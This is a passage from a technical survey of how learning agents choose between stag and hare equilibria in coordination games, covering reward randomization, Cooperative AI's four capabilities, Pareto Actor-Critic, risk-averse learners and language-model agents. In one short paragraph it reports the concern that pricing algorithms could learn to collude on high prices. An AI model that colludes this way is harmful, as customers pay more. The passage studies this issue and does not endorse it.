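Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020), in *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, instead penalise an agent when its partner gets less than the agent believes the partner expected. With a high enough penalty, joint stag becomes the only equilibrium in which neither agent randomises. In the running game, if the partner expects 2.5, the penalty must exceed 4 per unit of shortfall. If the partner expects only 2, the payoff from joint hare, the agent incurs no penalty when both hunt hare, so it has no added reason to switch. Agents that start with low expectations therefore have to raise them before the penalty can move them to stag.

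One experiment by Nguyen and colleagues is close to the case where only a single agent can be controlled. They placed one guilt-averse agent among agents that became more likely to hunt stag after their choice matched their partner's, and less likely after a mismatch. Adding the guilt-averse agent raised the average reward in small groups.

### Randomizing the rewards

Tang and colleagues made the most direct challenge to prosocial training. They tested it in Monster-Hunt, a variant of Markov Stag Hunt in which agents each gain 5 for catching the monster together, an agent that meets it alone loses 2, and an apple gives 2. Pairs trained on a shared reward earned significantly less than pairs trained with reward randomization, the researchers' own method.

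That method keeps the events that earn rewards but assigns them random values. A pair of agents trains by policy gradient in each altered game. The designer then tests every pair under the original rewards, keeps the best one and trains it further in the original game. In Monster-Hunt, useful alterations included making apples worthless and removing the penalty for meeting the monster alone. Some of the resulting pairs waited together in a corner for the monster. After further training, the agents met first and then chased the monster together.

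For matrix games, Tang and colleagues give a guarantee. If the four payoffs are uniform random draws between −1 and 1, and the starting probabilities are random too, N altered games produce a pair that plays joint stag with probability at least

1 − 0.6^N.

That is 92% for five games and over 99% for ten. Unlike the odds for ordinary restarts, these figures don't depend on how risky the original game is. The constant of 0.4 is slightly too high because the proof leaves out games in which both agents first move towards stag but then settle on different actions. With equally small steps, each altered game succeeds with probability 3/8, which still gives about 99% for ten games.

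The researchers also tested a simplified version of Agar.io, an online game in which players control cells that grow by eating smaller ones. Two learning agents can hunt computer-controlled cells more efficiently together, but the larger agent may eat its partner. The standard setting penalizes an agent for losing mass, while the aggressive setting has no such penalty. The scores below are averages over three training runs.

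| Training method | Standard | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| Own reward, with a bonus for unfamiliar states | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Own reward, best of several parallel runs | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Shared reward | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| Reward randomization | 4.3 | 8.9 |

In the standard setting, shared reward was the best of the altered rewards, and further training on the original reward raised its score from 3.8 to 4.3. In the aggressive setting, an agent lost nothing by being eaten and its partner earned a bonus, so agents with a shared reward learned to sacrifice themselves and rarely hunted together. The best altered reward in that setting was selfish and gave no bonus for eating the partner.

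Reward randomization requires the designer to know which events earn rewards. Zhou, Fu and colleagues removed that requirement in *Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization* (2022) by training each new policy to differ from earlier ones. Their method found the best equilibrium in both Monster-Hunt and Escalation.

These results show that shared reward is often a weak way to find good joint strategies. But Tang and colleagues trained both agents, chose the best pair, and tested shared reward only when both agents had it. Their results therefore don't answer the 2017 question, which is about a designer who controls one agent and can't change the rewards the other learns from.

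They came closer to that situation by training a single agent against a varied set of fixed partners from the altered games. In a ten-round stag hunt with h = 4, c = 3, m = 1 and g = −50, the agent hunted stag in 9.3 rounds on average with a partner that always did so. With a partner that never did, it still hunted stag in 3.6 rounds on average, receiving −50 each time, though this average varied widely between runs. Unlike the partners in the 2017 experiments, these partners were not learning.

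## Equilibrium selection in Cooperative AI research since 2020

Prosocial rewards and reward randomization change how a designer trains agents. Agents might also do better if they could talk to each other, commit to a plan or rely on shared rules. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed a research field around such abilities. It defines Cooperative AI as AI research that tries to help individuals, both people and machines, find ways to improve their joint welfare. Most of its authors worked at DeepMind, and one, Joel Leibo, had led the Wolfpack study.

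Dafoe and colleagues distinguished Cooperative AI from AI alignment, which concerns the "vertical" relationship between a machine and the person whose wishes it should carry out. Cooperative AI takes preferences as given and concerns "horizontal" relationships among parties with their own aims. They argued that machine learning had paid too much attention to games of pure conflict, such as chess. In their analysis, such games accounted for about 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers, but only 2% of those in economics papers.

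### Four capabilities and two small games

They describe the field as centring on four capabilities: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making credible commitments, and building institutions, which range from informal conventions to legal systems. Small games show why one capability is often not enough. In a one-sided assurance game, two researchers, Row and Column, each choose to work on problem C or problem D.

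| | Column: C | Column: D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: C** | 1, 1 | −0.1, 0 |
| **Row: D** | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

Column prefers C whatever Row does. Row doesn't mind which problem they work on, as long as they work on the same one. Without knowing Column's preferences, Row should choose C only if Column seems more than about 52% likely to do so. Once Row learns Column's payoffs, Row can predict that Column will choose C, and does the same. Understanding Column's preferences is enough for Row to coordinate here because the game has only one equilibrium.

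In the paper's stag hunt, two agents that hunt stag together get 1 each, an agent that hunts stag alone gets −1.2, and hare always pays 0. The critical belief p* is 1.2/2.2, or about 0.55, so hare is risk-dominant. Both agents can know all of this and still not know what to do, because each one's best choice depends on what it expects the other to choose. The paper discusses equilibrium selection throughout rather than in a separate chapter, and it presents communication, commitments and institutions as ways for agents to settle on one equilibrium.

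### Announcing stag

Dafoe and colleagues suggest that agents in a stag hunt communicate. If one agent announces that it will hunt stag and its partner believes it, the partner's best reply is to hunt stag too, and the first agent then does best by keeping its word. They use the economics term "self-committing" for such an announcement. They acknowledge in a footnote that the analysis is more complicated when agents reason about each other's reasoning.

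An objection from the game theorist Robert Aumann applies to the running game. An agent that has decided to hunt hare gets 3 if its partner hunts stag and 2 if it doesn't, so it also wants its partner to believe it will hunt stag. Agents therefore announce stag whichever they plan to hunt, and the listener learns nothing. A listener that thought its partner was 60% likely to hunt stag still thinks so after the announcement, and it hunts hare because 60% is below the critical belief of 2/3.

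The objection is much weaker in the matrix that Dafoe and colleagues use, because a hare hunter there gets 0 whatever its partner does and so gains nothing by lying. If the listener starts at even odds and only half of hare hunters falsely announce stag, hearing "stag" raises its belief that the speaker will hunt stag to 2/3, above the p* of 0.55. A hare hunter has a reason to lie only if c exceeds m. The two are equal in the matrix from the 2017 prosociality experiments and in Melting Pot's Stag Hunt in the Matrix, so hare hunters have no reason to lie in those games either. In the games that Tang and colleagues used, with c = 3 and m = 1, a hare hunter gains more by lying than it does in the running game.

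Even in the running game, announcements may work. The objection assumes that the speaker chose hare before speaking and won't reconsider. But if the speaker expects its partner to believe an announcement of stag, it should hunt stag, which would earn 4 instead of 3. If the partner hunts stag when it believes the announcement and hare when it doesn't, the speaker should keep its word only if it thinks the partner is more than two-thirds likely to believe it. This threshold is the same as before, but it now applies to the probability that the partner trusts the message.

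Agents that learn from scratch have no shared vocabulary, and Dafoe and colleagues point out that signals are meaningless to agents with no common ground. Such agents would have to learn what the signal "stag" means while also learning whether to believe it.

A commitment doesn't rely on trust in the same way. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent needs to commit to cooperating if and only if its partner does, but in the stag hunt it only needs to move first, in full view of its partner, and be unable to take the move back. In the running game, if the first agent hunts stag, its partner gets 4 for hunting stag and 3 for hunting hare, so it hunts stag. If the first agent hunts hare, its partner gets 0 for hunting stag and 2 for hunting hare, so it hunts hare. The first agent therefore earns 4 by hunting stag and 2 by hunting hare. The wolves in Wolfpack that waited beside the prey did something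 similar, although they could still leave.

Dafoe and colleagues describe two ways institutions can help. Some institutions, such as a convention about which side of the road to drive on, select among the equilibria a game already has. Others change the game itself by altering the payoffs or linking it to other games. The first kind would be enough for the stag hunt, since no player gains by switching to hare once everyone expects the others to hunt stag.

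### Reaching joint stag and getting stuck at hare

Dafoe and colleagues argue that agents often find it harder to reach a cooperative equilibrium than to maintain one. Agents already at the equilibrium know from experience that it benefits them, but agents elsewhere lack this evidence and must "jointly imagine or stumble towards" the equilibrium.

In the running game, experience can be misleading. Suppose both agents normally hunt hare, but each independently tries stag in 5% of rounds. They try it together in only one round in 400. An attempt at stag earns 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 on average, while hare earns 2.05. An agent that learns only from these rewards will try stag less and less. An agent that can reason about the payoffs could consider joint stag without having experienced it, but the quality of its reasoning depends on how accurately it models the game and its partner.

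Early choices matter because a poor equilibrium is hard to leave. Cooperation depends heavily on established vocabularies, norms and protocols, so Dafoe and colleagues worry that widespread deployment of AI systems could accidentally lock in poor equilibria. In a population playing the game from our running example, a new agent should hunt stag only if more than two-thirds of the agents it meets do so. If most agents hunt hare, a developer who trains a new agent to maximize the agent's own reward will therefore add another hare hunter.

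Agents developed separately may also fail to coordinate when they meet. One company's agents might settle on stag among themselves while another company's settle on hare. Each group is in equilibrium on its own, but when a stag hunter meets a hare hunter, the stag hunter gets 0 and the hare hunter gets 3.

The best equilibrium for the agents may be bad for other people. Dafoe and colleagues cite work suggesting that pricing algorithms could make collusion between firms more likely, even without explicit communication. For two sellers, the equivalent of both hunting stag may be both charging customers a high price.

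### Learning as if the partner will cooperate

Pareto Actor-Critic, an algorithm that Christianos and colleagues proposed in 2022, changes what an agent assumes about its partner during training, without using messages or commitments. Each agent learns a critic, a neural network that estimates the long-term reward from every combination of actions. For each of its own actions, the agent finds the partner's action that would give the agent the highest reward. It then updates its policy as if the partner would take that action.

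In the running game, this changes the comparison from 2 for stag and 2.5 for hare to 4 for stag and 3 for hare, so the agent moves towards stag however its partner behaves. The payoff for hunting stag alone, g, no longer matters because the comparison involves only h and c. Even at g = −100, where ordinary policy gradient almost never finds stag, the update would favour stag once the critic had learned the payoffs.

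This optimism makes sense only if the agents want the same outcome, so Christianos and colleagues restrict the algorithm to no-conflict games, in which all agents have the same most preferred outcomes. It could fail in a game like Chicken, where the agents prefer different outcomes. With the payoffs given earlier, an agent gets 3 if both cooperate, 4 if it defects against a cooperator and 0 if both defect. Two optimistic agents would each defect to try for the 4, and both would get 0, the lowest payoff in the game.

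The algorithm also needs centralised training, in which the critic has access to the whole state and every agent's actions. After training, each agent acts on its own observations alone.

The problem can arise even without selfishness. In the Climbing game, one of the test cases, two agents each choose A, B or C, and both receive the same reward.

| Row agent's action | Partner: A | Partner: B | Partner: C | Average with a random partner | Best case |
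|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.3 | 11 |
| B | −30 | 7 | 0 | −7.7 | 7 |
| C | 0 | 6 | 5 | 3.7 | 6 |

Against a random partner, C has by far the highest expected reward, although both agents receive 11 if they both choose A. A prosocial training reward would change nothing, because the agents' rewards are already identical. Two standard policy gradient methods settled on a worse outcome than both choosing A. Pareto Actor-Critic learned to choose A, as did Friends Q-learning, an older method that also makes optimistic assumptions about the partner. In another game, which has two equally good equilibria, Friends Q-learning failed because agents sometimes aimed for different equilibria and each lost 100, while Pareto Actor-Critic settled on one of the two.

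Christianos and colleagues also tested Pareto Actor-Critic on all 21 structurally distinct no-conflict games with two agents and two actions, with five runs of each. It reached the best equilibrium in every run, but 15 of the games have only one equilibrium and so don't test equilibrium selection. Three games resembling the stag hunt are more informative, because two simpler methods didn't solve them consistently.

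Pareto Actor-Critic also had an advantage in grid games. In one, two agents each received 1 for collecting food together and lost 0.6 after a failed attempt. Only Pareto Actor-Critic and an approximation of it that needs less computation had returns much above zero. In another, agents had to push a boulder together and were penalized for pushing alone. Pareto Actor-Critic had negative returns for the first half of training because its agents kept attempting the joint push, but it ended with the highest returns of any method tested.

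However, when the critic's estimates were based on the best case for everything after the next step, they overestimated future rewards, and agents did much worse in the food-collecting game. Christianos and colleagues corrected this by using several steps of actual rewards in each estimate before assuming the best case for the rest.

The computation required rises steeply with the number of agents, since ten agents with four actions each have more than a million joint actions. The approximation avoids this by considering agents in pairs, but it failed in a three-agent version of the Climbing game, where the best reward requires all three to coordinate. It worked with seven and nine agents in a combat game, though those tasks didn't carry the same risk of failed coordination. With many agents, exploration also becomes a problem again, because the agents may never find by chance a successful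 joint action from which the critic could learn.

In all these experiments, every agent used the same algorithm. A designer who controls only one agent might still benefit, provided the partner learns. Suppose an optimistic agent and a selfish one play the running game from even odds, with the earlier step size of 0.1. The optimistic agent always hunts stag after five updates, and its partner does so after ten. If the partner never learns and always hunts hare, the optimistic agent gets 0 in every round.

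### Preparing for an unreliable partner

*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* takes nearly the opposite approach. Its risk-averse learners give extra weight to partner behaviour that would hurt them. In one version, an agent values an uncertain reward at

−(1/λ) × log E[exp(−λ × reward)],

where E is the average over the partner's possible actions and λ measures risk aversion. As λ approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary average. For the running game, the formula gives a critical belief of

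p* = (1 + e^(−λ)) / (1 + e^(−λ) + e^(−3λ)).

This is 2/3 when λ is close to 0, about 0.88 when λ is 0.5 and about 0.96 when λ is 1. An agent can therefore need to be nearly certain about its partner before it hunts stag.

The grid stag hunt in the paper has h = 4, g = 0 and c = m = 2, so the threshold p* is 1/2 for an agent that isn't risk-averse. Any risk aversion raises p* and makes hare the safer choice, which fits the earlier finding that the most risk-averse pairs settled on hare.

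In the test with an unreliable partner, that partner took a fixed action, such as moving in one particular direction, with a set probability at each step. The stag pairs lost more, but they may still have ended up with at least as much as the hare pairs. A stag pair that normally earns 60 must lose two-thirds of that before it does worse than an undisturbed hare pair, which earns about 20.

The case for risk aversion is stronger in Overcooked, a game where two agents prepare and deliver soup together. Moderate risk aversion reduced returns only slightly when agents worked with their usual partners. When a partner misbehaved 30% of the time, moderately risk-averse agents kept 60–80% of their return, while agents with little or no risk aversion kept less than 40%. Optimism about partners therefore suits a designer who can train all the agents together, but some risk aversion is more useful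 when partners may be unreliable.

### Language models that already lean towards stag

Agents built on language models don't begin with random behaviour, so they may avoid the early drift towards hare. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) tests such agents in a stag hunt where ten players choose at the same time. Hare gives a payoff of 12, while stag gives 20 if all ten choose it and 0 otherwise.

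Stag is the better choice only if the chance that all nine others choose it is above 12/20, or 0.6. If the others choose independently and with the same probability, each must choose stag with probability above 0.6^(1/9), or about 0.945. If each chose stag with probability 0.5, all nine would hunt stag in an average of one round in 512.

The agents were copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, and couldn't send messages. Each group played 20 rounds. In the basic setting, an agent knew its own history, whether the last hunt had succeeded and how many agents had chosen hare. Each round's rewards counted for 5% less than the previous round's. Groups earned 2,082 on average, compared with about 2,566 for always hunting stag and about 1,540 for always hunting hare.

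Ilami and Heydari call this near-optimal, but the groups achieved only about half of the possible gain over hare. They still did far better than the expected initial performance of agents starting from random choices. The researchers required all ten agents to hunt stag because the model coordinated too easily under weaker rules.

The prompt may have helped, because it names the game and tells agents that everyone earns far more when the group coordinates on stag. The model may also have encountered descriptions of the stag hunt in its training data. The experiment can't show whether the agents reasoned about one another or followed the prompt and familiar advice.

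The study mainly tested whether agents do better when they can see what particular others did in earlier rounds. In the stag hunt, the average score rose to 2,408 when every agent could see every other agent's past choices, but scores showed no reliable trend across the seven levels of information tested. Individual runs with full information tended to score slightly lower than runs without it, so a few very poor runs probably pulled down the average in the basic setting.

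Information about others had a clearer effect in a public goods game, where an agent earns more by contributing less to a shared pool. Groups earned an average of 9,299 without information about individual agents and 5,514 with full information, because agents copied one another's low contributions. So an operator who doesn't know which kind of game the agents are playing can't assume that letting them observe one another will help.
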